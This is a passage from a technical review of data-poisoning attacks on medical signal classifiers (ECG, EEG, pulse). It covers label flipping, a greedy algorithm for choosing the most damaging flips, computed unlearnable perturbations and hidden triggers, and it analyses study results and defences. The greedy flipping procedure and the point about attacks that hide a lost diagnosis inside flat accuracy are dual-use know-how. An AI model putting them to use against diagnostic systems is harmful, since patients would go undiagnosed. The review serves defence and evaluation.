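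Decision trees also use a majority vote. A tree splits the data through a series of tests on the features, and the majority label in each final group, or leaf, becomes the diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues show that flipping labels at the same rate in every class shrinks the measured benefit of every possible split by the same factor, for at least some common measures, so the best split stays the best. But the leaves must be large. In their tests, 50 examples per leaf were enough to withstand a flip rate of 30%, while trees with very small leaves were not robust even with 20,000 training examples. A random forest also takes a vote across its trees, which cancels some of the remaining random error.

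Boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them in sequence. AdaBoost, the classic version, gives more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong. Flipped examples keep gaining weight because a tree that classifies them correctly is counted as wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) notes that AdaBoost is highly susceptible even to equal flips. So knowing that a classifier is a tree ensemble isn't enough to predict how it will respond to flipped labels.

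A support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. It gives each recording a score f(x), positive for sick and negative for healthy, and penalises errors with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. If a clearly sick patient scores 3, flipping the label raises the loss from 0 to 4. For a borderline patient who scores 0.2, flipping raises it only from 0.8 to 1.2. False labels on the clearest cases therefore have the most influence on the boundary.

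Ghosh and colleagues compared the models under equal flips and always tested them on correct labels. The first task in the table is artificial. It has 40,000 points, 90% of them in one class, and a straight line separates the classes. The second is a breast cancer dataset with 683 cases, and neither task uses physiological signals.

| Task | Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
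| Straight line | Decision tree | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Straight line | Random forest | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Straight line | SVM | 99.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Breast cancer | Decision tree | 92.4% | 90.5% | 83.7% |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 96.1% | 96.3% | 91.9% |
| Breast cancer | SVM | 96.4% | 95.3% | 83.5% |

On the first task, the SVM's accuracy fell to the share of the larger class, so it had apparently stopped recognising the smaller one. In a diagnostic setting that would mean a sensitivity near zero, caused by flips that should not move the ideal boundary. The breast cancer results are less certain, because at 40% flips the SVM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points over ten runs. On a third task, a checkerboard, Ghosh and colleagues also flipped 40% of one class and 20% of the other. The tree and forest stayed above 99% accuracy, while the SVM fell to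 69%. The formula predicts little harm from unequal flips on this task, because the classes do not overlap.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* proves that neural networks trained on labels flipped at equal rates approach the best possible classifier as the training data grow, but adds that they typically do not when the rates are unequal. The guarantee does not extend to a network trained on a few dozen patients. How much such a network memorises depends on its size and on how long it is trained.

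*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) reports far more damage than any of this predicts. It used recordings from phones worn by 30 volunteers during six activities, such as walking and sitting. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a neural network's accuracy fell from 94% to 27% and a random forest's from 92% to 45%. But 80% of the labels for each activity were still correct, and the false ones were spread across the other five activities. Even a classifier that copied the label of a single similar recording should have kept its accuracy well above 50%. Something other than random flipping probably contributed, so the result is a poor guide to diagnostic classifiers.

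### Choosing which labels to flip

Whether by error or attack, which recordings get a wrong label can depend on the signal. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that in practice some examples are more likely than others to be mislabelled. An attacker can concentrate false labels on the examples where each does the most damage.

In the worked example, the borderline group has 100 recordings, 60 of them labelled sick. Flipping 11 of those labels leaves 49, less than half, so the classifier classifies the whole group as healthy. These 11 flips, 1.1% of the data, cause the same missed diagnoses as the 60 random flips did. About 34 random flips from sick to healthy could have had the same effect. Another 41 flips in the group with clear signs would bring its share of sick labels below half too, so the classifier would classify everyone as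 healthy after 52 flips in total.

Diochnos gives a general version for signals that fully determine the diagnosis. An attacker who can flip slightly more than 5% of the labels can cause an error rate of at least 10%, because falsifying a bare majority of a group's labels is enough to make the classifier misdiagnose the whole group. Ambiguous groups require even fewer flips, since some of their unaltered labels already match the diagnosis the attacker wants.

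Real data do not come sorted into groups, so the attacker has to search. Let S be the set of labels to flip, with at most k members, and let θ_S be the parameters that the classifier learns after those flips. The attacker's problem is:

choose S to maximise V(θ_S), where θ_S minimises the training loss on the flipped labels

Here V is the error or loss on separate, correctly labelled recordings. The optimisation is two-level, or bilevel, because the attacker must solve a new version of the developer's training problem to evaluate each choice of S. With 100 recordings and 20 flips, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

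In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) classify finding the most damaging label flips for SVMs as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They propose several approximations. One temporarily lets each label take values between "sick" and "healthy", so that the attacker can follow the slope of the error and then round the labels. Another looks for clusters of labels that do more damage when flipped together than separately.

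The best-known shortcut is simpler. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones:

1. Flip one training label, retrain the classifier and measure its loss on the separate recordings.
2. Undo that flip and repeat the test for every other label.
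3. Keep the single flip that caused the greatest loss.
4. Start again from the altered dataset until the budget runs out.

The algorithm can miss pairs of flips that do damage only together. It needs 1,810 retrainings to choose 20 flips among 100 examples, which is easy for a small linear model. Flipping 10% of Aggul's segments one by one would take about 21 million retrainings. The attacker's search is much easier when labels apply to whole patients, since flipping the diagnoses of 12 of the 121 children would take 1,386 retrainings.

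Paudice and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier with hinge loss, using 100 training examples from each of three datasets. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 for breast cancer, 6.0 for handwritten digits and 4.5 for spam. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, features, algorithm and loss function, an assumption they call unrealistic but useful as a worst case. They did not test flipping the same number of labels at random, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from carefully choosing which labels to flip.

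A label-flipping attack on a classifier trained with hinge loss will probably target cases far from the decision boundary. These false labels stand out among their neighbours, so a relabelling defence can find and correct them. If the classifier instead decides each case by a vote among its neighbours, the easiest targets are borderline cases, where a false label looks like honest disagreement between annotators. The model therefore affects both which flipped labels do the most damage and how likely someone is to notice them.

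Finding which labels to flip is harder with neural networks because the attacker cannot solve the training problem exactly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that simulate a few steps of training and calculate how a change to the data would alter the result. Researchers have mostly used these methods to alter inputs rather than labels. Zhao and colleagues describe FLIP, a label-only method by Jha and colleagues, which plants a backdoor by choosing labels that make training follow a path similar to a backdoored model's. The attacker does not need to alter any of the training signals, so a dishonest annotator could plant a backdoor as well as cause ordinary misdiagnoses.

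*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) can, in some cases, replace the greedy guess with an exact count of the fewest flips that would change one prediction. The method measures how much each training label contributes to the scores for that test case, sorts the labels by the effect of flipping them, and adds up the effects until they exceed the lead of the winning diagnosis. If "sick" leads by 1.0 and the two most influential flips would cut the lead by 0.6 and 0.5, it takes two flips to change the diagnosis. An attacker could use this count to see how many flips a particular misdiagnosis requires, and a hospital could use it to work out how many false labels that patient's diagnosis could withstand.

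## How error grows with the share of poisoned data

In theory, a classifier that copies the label of one similar recording should lose accuracy in proportion to the poisoning rate, while one that takes a vote among many should stay about as accurate until the false labels are close to a majority. Few researchers have measured this relationship on physiological signals, and the most detailed measurements come from a study of workplace security.

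### An EEG experiment with four risk levels

Zhang, Umar and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Data Poison Attacks on Human Emotion Evaluation Systems*, attacked classifiers meant to identify employees who might harm their employer. Seventeen volunteers at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi wore an inexpensive headset with five electrodes. Each sample had 25 features, one for each of five frequency bands at each electrode, and one of four labels: normal, low risk, medium risk or high risk. The labels described a supposed threat to a company, not a medical condition, so the experiment did not directly measure missed disease.

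The team used 80% of the 1,550 samples for training and the remaining 310 for testing. They flipped 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Under a one-way rule, every flipped label became "high risk". The table gives the percentage accuracy of six models under this rule. Extra Trees is a variant of the random forest, XGBoost is a form of boosting, and the neural network is small.

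| One-way rule | Clean | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.68 | 96.77 | 73.87 | 50.32 | 24.19 |
| Extra Trees | 99.35 | 95.48 | 73.55 | 49.68 | 24.19 |
| Random forest | 90.97 | 86.77 | 60.97 | 34.51 | 24.19 |
| XGBoost | 85.48 | 84.19 | 60.65 | 37.10 | 24.19 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.65 | 78.71 | 57.42 | 41.61 | 24.19 |
| Neural network | 76.13 | 43.55 | 42.26 | 39.68 | 24.19 |

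Under a cyclic rule, low risk became normal, normal became medium, medium became high, and high became low.

| Cyclic rule | Clean | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.68 | 96.77 | 76.45 | 57.74 | 21.61 |
| Extra Trees | 99.35 | 95.48 | 78.39 | 60.32 | 20.97 |
| Random forest | 90.97 | 88.71 | 80.00 | 50.00 | 14.52 |
| XGBoost | 85.48 | 84.10 | 75.16 | 54.19 | 14.52 |
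| Nearest neighbours | 80.65 | 79.35 | 68.39 | 50.00 | 18.06 |
| Neural network | 76.13 | 43.55 | 39.68 | 34.84 | 16.77 |

AdaBoost's accuracy under the cyclic rule stayed fairly close to the share of training labels left intact, which was 95%, 75%, 50% and 25%. A classifier that copied the label of one similar training sample would behave in much the same way. One that learned the most common label among many similar samples would have lost almost nothing with 25% of labels poisoned, because three in four were still correct. The random forest came closer to this, losing 11 points at 25% poisoning, compared with 23 for AdaBoost. It lost another 30 points by 50% poisoning, where true and false labels were equally common. At 75%, the false label was more common, and the forest did worse than AdaBoost because it had learned the false label more thoroughly.

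AdaBoost started with the highest accuracy and kept much of its lead at low poisoning rates, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was the most resilient model. At 25% poisoning under the cyclic rule, however, the random forest was more accurate and had changed less.

### One class at a time

All six models end at 24.19% accuracy under the one-way rule. About three quarters of the samples belong to classes other than high risk, so relabelling 75% of the training data as "high risk" leaves almost no examples of the other classes to learn from. The models predicted "high risk" for every EEG sample in the test set and were right for 75 of the 310. Their precision, the share of predictions for a class that are correct, was 24.19% for high risk and counted as zero for the three classes they never predicted. The average over the four classes is 6.05%, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report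 for every model.

The lower rates also appear to have wiped out whole classes. AdaBoost classified 309 test samples correctly after clean training, 229 at a rate of 25%, 156 at 50% and 75 at 75%. Each step reduced the count by 73 to 81 samples, which is about the size of one class. At 50%, AdaBoost's reported average precision was 33.19%, close to the 33% or so expected if two classes had disappeared and the others had survived. It would have been about 83% if the attacker had spread the flips evenly over the three other classes and AdaBoost had reproduced its training labels.

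The test loss is further evidence of this. At 25%, AdaBoost's accuracy was similar under the two rules, but its average cross-entropy loss was 7.5 under the one-way rule and 0.7 under the cyclic rule. A loss of 7.5 with about a quarter of the answers wrong means that the model gave the true class a probability of almost zero in those cases, as a classifier does for a class it has hardly seen.

The decline in the one-way table is therefore straight because the four classes are nearly equal in size, and each additional 25% of flipped labels eliminates one of them. It is a poor guide to the effect of scattered false labels, and it would look very different for a heartbeat dataset where one type makes up 83% of the data.

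### How far to trust the EEG figures

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they kept each volunteer's samples together when they divided the data, but they probably did not. The reported accuracies fit a test set of exactly 310 samples, or 20.0% of the total, and dividing 17 people into two groups would rarely produce that share. If the samples were instead divided individually, most test samples would have had similar samples from the same person in the training set, since each person contributed 91 on average. A model could then copy the labels of those samples, which would help to explain why AdaBoost and Extra Trees are almost perfect on clean data and why their accuracy follows the share of intact labels. On new people, the clean accuracy would probably be lower, and accuracy could fall faster or more slowly as the share of poisoned data grows.

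The neural network's result at 5% is hard to attribute to poisoning. Its accuracy fell 33 points when 62 of 1,240 labels changed, reached the same value under both rules, and then fell only another one to four points when the number of false labels rose fivefold. A training run that failed to converge could produce this pattern, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show whether this happened. Small differences elsewhere in the tables deserve caution for the same reason. For example, the nearest-neighbour model's drop at 5% under the one-way rule amounts to six test samples.

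The same group published overlapping results in *Data Poisoning Attacks on EEG Signal-based Risk Assessment Systems* (2023), which covers four of the models, and in *Explainable Label-flipping Attacks on Human Emotion Assessment System* (2023), which covers two. The numbers are the same, so these papers report the same experiment rather than replicate it. Later work from the university, including *Data Poisoning Against Federated Learning* by Alsereidi, Awadallah and colleagues and *Investigating How Data Poising Attacks Can Impact An EEG-Based Federated Learning Model* (2024), studies label flipping in federated learning. No independent replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

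### Wrong labels in pulse recordings

A much larger experiment used photoplethysmography (PPG), in which a light sensor, usually on a finger, tracks the pulse through changes in blood volume. Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, trained classifiers to decide whether a 30-second recording was good enough to use. They were studying accidental annotation errors but simulated them by deliberately flipping labels, as an attacker would. A diagnostic system may depend on this kind of quality check, but the check is not itself a diagnosis.

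The training set held more than 78,000 recordings from 3,764 intensive-care patients, and 70% of the recordings were good. The test set came from 13 stroke patients in a different unit, none of whom were in the training set. Of the four models, one neural network used the waveform as input, another used an image of the waveform, and the SVM and XGBoost used hand-made features.

For the one-way flips, Ding and colleagues reported the percentage of a single class that was flipped, so flipping half of the bad recordings changes only 15% of all labels. The table lists their accuracies, in percent, and also gives this overall poisoning rate.

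| Flips | Share of all labels | Waveform network | Picture network | SVM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at random | 10% | 96.8 | 97.2 | 91.8 | 94.9 |
| 50% at random | 50% | 73.3 | 76.7 | 61.4 | 71.8 |
| 10% of good to bad | 7% | 96.8 | 96.6 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| 50% of good to bad | 35% | 85.4 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 83.1 |
| 10% of bad to good | 3% | 97.1 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| 50% of bad to good | 15% | 87.3 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 87.1 |

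With 10% of labels flipped at random, both networks still classified about 97% of recordings correctly. One-way flips did more harm per flipped label. The waveform network's accuracy fell to 87% when half of the bad recordings, or 15% of the data, were labelled "good". Ding and colleagues also compared the types of error at 10,000 flips each and found that changing bad to good lowered accuracy by about nine points more than the other two did. The formula for one-way flips suggests a likely reason. Ten thousand labels are 42% of the bad recordings but only 18% of the good ones, so changing bad to good moves the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.86, while changing good to bad moves it only to 0.61 (measured from the other side).

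Flipping 50% of the labels at random leaves them with no information, yet the picture network still scored 76.7%, better than the 69.6% it would get by calling every test recording good. Ding and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on a validation set, a portion of the data held back during training. If the validation labels were correct, this selection would have favoured networks that happened to work. An attacker who can edit the whole dataset would corrupt those labels too, so the networks' apparent resistance may depend on correct validation labels that a hospital under attack would not have.

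Flipped labels also had an early effect that did not show up in accuracy. After training on clean labels, the waveform network gave almost every recording with an artefact a near-zero probability of being good. With only 10% of labels flipped, its probabilities spread out widely, even for recordings without artefacts. This agrees with the prediction that false labels pull probabilities towards the middle before they change many answers.

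All the test recordings come from 13 people, which limits how precisely these accuracies describe performance on new patients. Signal quality is also easier to classify than most diagnoses, because the annotators followed strict written criteria and could check them against the waveform and a simultaneous ECG. When five annotators labelled the same 100 recordings, their agreement (kappa) was 0.87.

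### Wrong labels in ECG diagnosis

The closest evidence for actual diagnosis comes from a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Mitigating Label Noise in ECG Data* (Manouras and Pediaditis, 2025). It describes a neural network trained on two public ECG collections, PTB-XL with five diagnostic classes and CODE-15% with seven, after 20% or 40% of the training labels had been replaced. The replacements were either drawn from all the other labels with equal probability or limited to plausible confusions chosen with a cardiologist's help, such as labelling a heart attack as normal.

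They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a single disease, this is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Dataset | Type of error | Clean | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Any other class | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
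| PTB-XL | Plausible confusions | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CODE-15% | Any other class | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| CODE-15% | Plausible confusions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The decline in AUROC shows that the network had become worse at ranking patients, because AUROC does not depend on where a hospital sets its cut-off. With unlimited data, evenly spread flips should leave the ranking intact. Manouras and Pediaditis attribute the loss to the network memorising false labels, which is consistent with the smaller losses on CODE-15%, the larger collection. In all four rows, the first 20% of wrong labels did more damage than the next 20%, the opposite of what a vote among similar recordings would produce.

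The thesis gives a single value for each condition and no margin of error, so the gap between the two types of error may be due to chance. The CODE-15% recordings were also shuffled before the split, which could have put recordings from the same patient in both sets.

An attacker would probably poison less than 10% of the data. The pulse study tested such rates only with one-way flips. The thesis did not test them, because Manouras and Pediaditis expected them to have little effect on a well-regularised model. Some medical imaging results contradict that expectation. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 papers, cites one experiment in which randomly flipping 2% of labels significantly affected predictions from chest X-rays. Another found a large increase in error with 10% wrong labels. The review suggests that small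 datasets suffer most. Only five of the 60 papers used heart or pulse signals, so no safe rate is yet known for this kind of data.

### Slopes, plateaus and sudden drops

Experiments on images are cleaner and offer a useful comparison for how error grows with the share of poisoned data, though not for how large it gets. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly relabelled 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 small pictures in each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. A random forest lost at most 0.8 points at any of these rates. Logistic regression declined steadily on the digits, losing 2.4 points at 5% and 7.1 points at 20%. On the clothing, a linear SVM lost 5.2 points at 5% and only slightly more at higher rates, reaching 6.0 points at 20%.

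The forest's plateau contrasts with its 11-point loss at 25% in the EEG experiment. One difference is that Khan and Abusager scattered the false labels over nine other classes, so at 20% each wrong class received only about 2% of the labels for a given type of picture. The cyclic EEG attack gave all of a class's false labels to the same neighbouring class, so 25% of the class's examples had that one wrong label and 75% had the correct one. The forest also had more than twice as many examples per class in the picture experiment.

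Error can also rise suddenly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a quantum classifier that separates hostile network traffic from harmless traffic. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the hostile training examples as harmless did not measurably affect how well it caught attacks. At 15%, or 170 labels, it missed 38.7% of attacks. By the one-way formula, the cut-off moves smoothly through 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59 at these rates, so a jump of this size requires either many cases whose probabilities lie in a narrow band or a change in the solution that training finds. The paper reports a change in the solution, with every run settling on the same degraded one somewhere between 10% and 15%.

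A diagnostic classifier could in principle also show no damage when 5% or 10% of its training data is poisoned, but have a much higher error rate at 15%. A developer who tested only the two lower shares and extrapolated from them would badly underestimate the error at 15%.

### Flat accuracy and a failed class

Even a carefully measured accuracy curve can miss the failure of an entire diagnosis. Overall accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for each class, weighted by how common the classes are in the test set. If class c makes up a share π_c of the test cases and the classifier recognises a share s_c of them, then:

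accuracy = Σ_c π_c s_c

Suppose poisoning lowers the sensitivity to one class, s_k, and leaves the sensitivity to the others unchanged. Accuracy then falls by the loss in s_k times π_k, the class's share of the data. Since sensitivity can fall by at most 100 points, accuracy can fall by at most π_k. *Poisoned Acoustics* gives this bound as ΔAcc ≤ β, where β is the attacked class's share.

The accuracy loss in the EEG experiment almost exactly matches this limit. When the one-way attack apparently erased a class with about 80 of the 310 test samples, or 25.8%, AdaBoost's accuracy fell by 25.8 points. A drop that large would be easy to notice. If supraventricular beats made up 2.5% of a test set, as they do in the MIT-BIH database, misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 2.5 points. For the Wolff-Parkinson-White recordings, which are outnumbered 471 to one, the drop would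 be at most 0.2 points.

The bound in *Poisoned Acoustics* holds only if the classifier does no worse overall on the other classes, although the paper states that it holds for any model and any method of attack. An attack on a class with 3% of the data could lower accuracy by 11 points if it also made the classifier miss one in ten cases of a class with 80% of the data. The bound should also use the targeted class's share of the test set. *Poisoned Acoustics* uses its share of the training set, which gives the same answer only if the two sets have similar proportions.

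One-way flips towards a common class will usually meet the condition, since they make the classifier more likely to name that class and so tend to raise sensitivity to it. This may partly explain why accuracy in the vehicle experiment stayed at 87.6% even though the poisoned classifier called 95.7% of trucks cars. Even if the clean classifier had recognised every truck, so that these errors lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, a three-point gain in sensitivity to cars, which made up 84% of the clips, would have cancelled the loss. The clean classifier may also have recognised few trucks to begin with, since it was only three points more accurate than a program that always answered "car".

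The attack also relabelled a much larger share of the trucks than 0.5%. The 48 false labels covered 18% of all the trucks in the collection and 26% of the about 182 trucks in the training set. The 26% share moves the cut-off to 0.68. Higher rates added nothing, with 94.9% of trucks misclassified at 1% and 95.7% at 2%. The paper tested no lower rates, so it does not show how few false labels would have been enough. The row for 2% lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained, which casts some doubt on the counts.

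A small loss of accuracy can sometimes be noticed, although the paper describes it as invisible. In a test set of 1,400 clips, an accuracy of 87.6% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a drop of 2.6 points would stand out to someone who knew the accuracy without poisoning. The paper's description is close to true for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, where 0.2 points are at stake, because at 95% accuracy, reducing the standard error to even 0.1 points would take almost 50,000 test recordings.

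The same calculation applies to groups of patients. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that doctors miss cardiovascular disease more often in women, which gives women's records a higher rate of false "healthy" labels. If an attacker concentrated label flips in one small group, and other patients' diagnoses did not get worse, overall accuracy could fall by at most that group's share of the test set.

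### When the test labels are wrong too

These measurements assume correct test labels. Suppose instead that a task has two possible diagnoses and that a share r of the test labels is flipped, independently of the classifier's mistakes. A correct answer then counts as correct only if its label is intact, while a wrong answer counts as correct if its label is flipped. Diochnos's formula for the measured error rate, rewritten for a true accuracy A, gives an observed accuracy of:

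A(1 − r) + (1 − A)r

The table applies the formula to three classifiers.

| True accuracy | 5% of test labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 56% |

More accurate classifiers appear to lose more accuracy. With K possible diagnoses, and with both false labels and wrong answers spread evenly, the last term becomes (1 − A)r/(K − 1), because a false label matches a wrong answer less often than it does with only two diagnoses.

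If a researcher flips labels before dividing the data into training and test sets, a classifier unaffected by the poison will still seem to fall from 95% to 77% accuracy as the poisoning rate rises to 20%. The decline is nearly a straight line and looks much like AdaBoost's in the cyclic EEG attack. The one-way results in that experiment are evidence that flipped test labels did not cause AdaBoost's decline. If Zhang and colleagues had also flipped the test labels, a model that always answered "high risk" would have scored close to 100% at the highest rate instead of 24.19%.

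When someone knows the flip rate, they can recover the true accuracy by solving the formula for A:

A = (observed accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r)

If 10% of test labels are flipped, an observed accuracy of 86% corresponds to a true accuracy of 95%. In practice r, the share of wrong labels, is usually unknown, and unintentional labeling errors alone can make it large. Wei and colleagues found estimates of variability within and between medical observers ranging from 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and dataset. They recommend testing on verified labels whenever possible.

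The correction fails when false labels follow the same pattern in the training and test sets. If an attacker relabels every borderline recording as healthy before the split, the classifier learns to call such recordings healthy, and its answers match the false test labels. The observed accuracy is then higher than the true accuracy. Splitting segments at random has a similar effect, because segments from one patient can fall in both sets and the classifier is scored as correct when it repeats that patient's false diagnosis. Splitting by patient removes this second effect, but detecting the misdiagnosed borderline cases still requires correct test labels.

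## Altered recordings and hidden triggers

An attacker who controls a sensor, or the link between a sensor and a server, can poison the training data by altering the recordings, even if they never see the labels. The damage depends more on whether a classifier can use the changes to predict the label than on their size.

| Change | What goes in | What the classifier learns | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
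| Added noise | Random disturbance unrelated to the diagnosis | The real signs of disease, less distinctly | Confidence, then accuracy |
| Computed perturbation | Small changes calculated with the help of a model | The perturbation instead of the signs of disease | Diagnosis of ordinary recordings |
| Trigger | The same pattern in many recordings, usually with a false label | The real signs, plus a rule that the pattern means the chosen diagnosis | Diagnosis of recordings that contain the pattern |

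### Noise and one-sided shifts

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from one feature, such as the width of the QRS spike. On a suitable scale, healthy people average 0 and sick people average 2, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equally large, the best cut-off is 1, which gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity.

An attacker then adds random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, to every training recording. Both groups spread out but their averages don't change, so the cut-off remains 1 and new patients receive the same diagnoses as before. Only the probabilities change, so a patient with a value of 2 has a 73% probability of disease under the noisy classifier, compared with 88% under the clean one. As with evenly flipped labels, the noise does harm mainly when data are scarce or when a hospital uses a probability cut-off other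 than 50%.

Shifting only one group does more damage. If the attacker instead raises the feature by 1 in every healthy training recording, the cut-off moves to 1.5. Sensitivity drops to 69% and specificity rises to 93%, while accuracy falls only from 84% to 81%. But the attacker has to know or guess which recordings come from healthy people, which is difficult for someone who intercepts signals without labels.

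Direction matters even more when the classifier receives a whole waveform. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 300 samples in a heartbeat by a weight wⱼ and adds the results. If an attacker changes every sample by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε Σ|wⱼ|. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is only ε√(Σwⱼ²). When the weights are equally large, the attacker's effect is √300, or about 17, times as large as the typical random effect.

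Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested an evasion attack on EEG classifiers in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They slightly mixed the channels of each test recording, so that every electrode's signal contained a little of the others. A random mixture lowered one network's balanced accuracy on new people from 66.0% to 64.8%, but a mixture calculated to cause errors lowered it to 48.3%, no better than guessing between the two classes.

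### Perturbations computed to mislead training

In ordinary training, the algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make the loss small. An attacker can also adjust the recordings. Each recording xᵢ receives its own perturbation δᵢ, no larger than a limit ρ, and the attacker looks for the values of both θ and δ that minimise:

(1/N) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The attacker alternates between updating a stand-in model and updating the perturbations, then discards the model and releases the altered recordings with their correct labels. A developer's classifier can reach a low loss by using the perturbations to predict the labels, so it is likely to learn little about the shape of a heartbeat. It then fails on new patients' recordings, which lack the perturbations.

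Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series* to protect privacy. People who did not want companies to train on their data could add the perturbation before sharing it. It could also ruin a medical dataset. The team limited each change to 5% of the recording's largest value. For an ECG whose tallest spike is 1 millivolt, that is 0.05 millivolts, or half a millimetre on standard ECG paper.

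The tests used a small recurrent network, which reads a signal one step at a time, and two ECG collections. ECG5000 contains 5,000 heartbeats of five types from a single patient with severe heart failure. The other contains recordings from more than one electrode, divided into two classes. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered test recordings.

| Change to every training recording | ECG5000 | Two-class ECG |
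|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 87.4 |
| Half of the recording hidden | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| One shared perturbation, over half of the recording | 41.6 | 20.2 |
| Individual perturbations, over 20% | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Individual perturbations, over 50% | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Individual perturbations, over 100% | 7.4 | 2.6 |

Slightly altering a fifth of each heartbeat lowered the score on ECG5000 by 78 points. Hiding half of each heartbeat destroys far more information but lowered the score by only 16 points, so simply damaging the recordings is a weak form of poisoning.

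The lowest figures are hard to explain. With two equally common classes, a network that had learned nothing would get about half of the answers right, but this one got 2.6%, so it must have learned something close to the reverse of the correct rule. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) distinguishes noise that minimises the training loss from noise that maximises it, and the second kind could produce this result. It might give a normal heartbeat faint features of an arrhythmia while its label stays "normal", and a classifier trained on it could learn to associate those features with normal heartbeats. But Jiang's team used loss-minimising noise, which should reduce accuracy to about chance, not far below it.

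They also altered every training recording. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which introduced the idea for photographs, reports that a network still performed well when 80% of the images had the noise, because it could learn from the clean 20%. An intruder who altered 5% of a hospital's recordings would therefore generally achieve little. A single class is easier to attack. When only the pictures of birds had the noise, the network failed to learn to recognize birds. In the MIT-BIH database, an attacker might be able to make supraventricular beats unlearnable by altering one recording segment in forty.

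### Impossible features and removable changes

Some attackers can edit a table of computed features but not the waveforms behind it. These features constrain one another. The maximum cannot be smaller than the mean, and the standard deviation cannot exceed half the distance between the minimum and maximum. The interval before one heartbeat is also the interval after the previous one. A calculation that pushes each feature in the most harmful direction without enforcing these rules may produce a combination that no heartbeat could have.

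A row of features that no waveform could produce can still poison a classifier if the developers receive only the feature table. A hospital that keeps the waveforms could recompute the features and find the rows that differ. An attacker who alters the sensor's output must instead find a waveform that yields the features they want, and there may be none.

A waveform can look wrong even if it is physiologically possible. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), an early version of Han's study on atrial fibrillation, clinicians tried to tell original ECGs from altered ones in 100 pairs. They found this much easier when the researchers had computed the perturbations with a standard method than when the researchers had smoothed the changes. Alterations to EEGs are less likely to be noticed, since few users look at the raw traces.

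Processing can remove a change before training begins. The usual frequency filters are linear, so filtering an altered recording gives the same result as filtering the recording and the alteration separately and adding them:

F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

A typical ECG filter removes almost all of any rapid flicker an attacker adds to a recording, so the classifier trains on practically clean data. Rescaling each recording to run from 0 to 1 cancels a constant added to every sample. Neither step helps if the attacker alters the data afterwards, or if the alteration has the same frequencies as the heartbeat. A filter strong enough to remove such an alteration would also remove diagnostic information.

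Image compression has a similar effect. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) notes that compression discards the fine, high-frequency detail that makes up many inconspicuous triggers.

### Onim and Thapliyal's comparison

Onim and Thapliyal tested flipped labels and perturbed signals on the same classifier, a rare direct comparison for physiological data. They summarised the signals as statistical features, reduced these to 12 numbers and trained a linear SVM. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five rounds that each used a different fifth of the data for validation.

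| Data | People | Labels | Clean | Labels flipped | Targeted poisoning | Signals perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting recordings | 22 | 1 | 85.0 | 63.2 | – | 83.7 |
| Heart signals and sounds | 24 | 2 | 99.98 | 49.6 | 30.5 | 62.3 |
| Stress, from a wristband | 40 | 3 | 80.8 | 43.9 | 47.8 | 75.8 |

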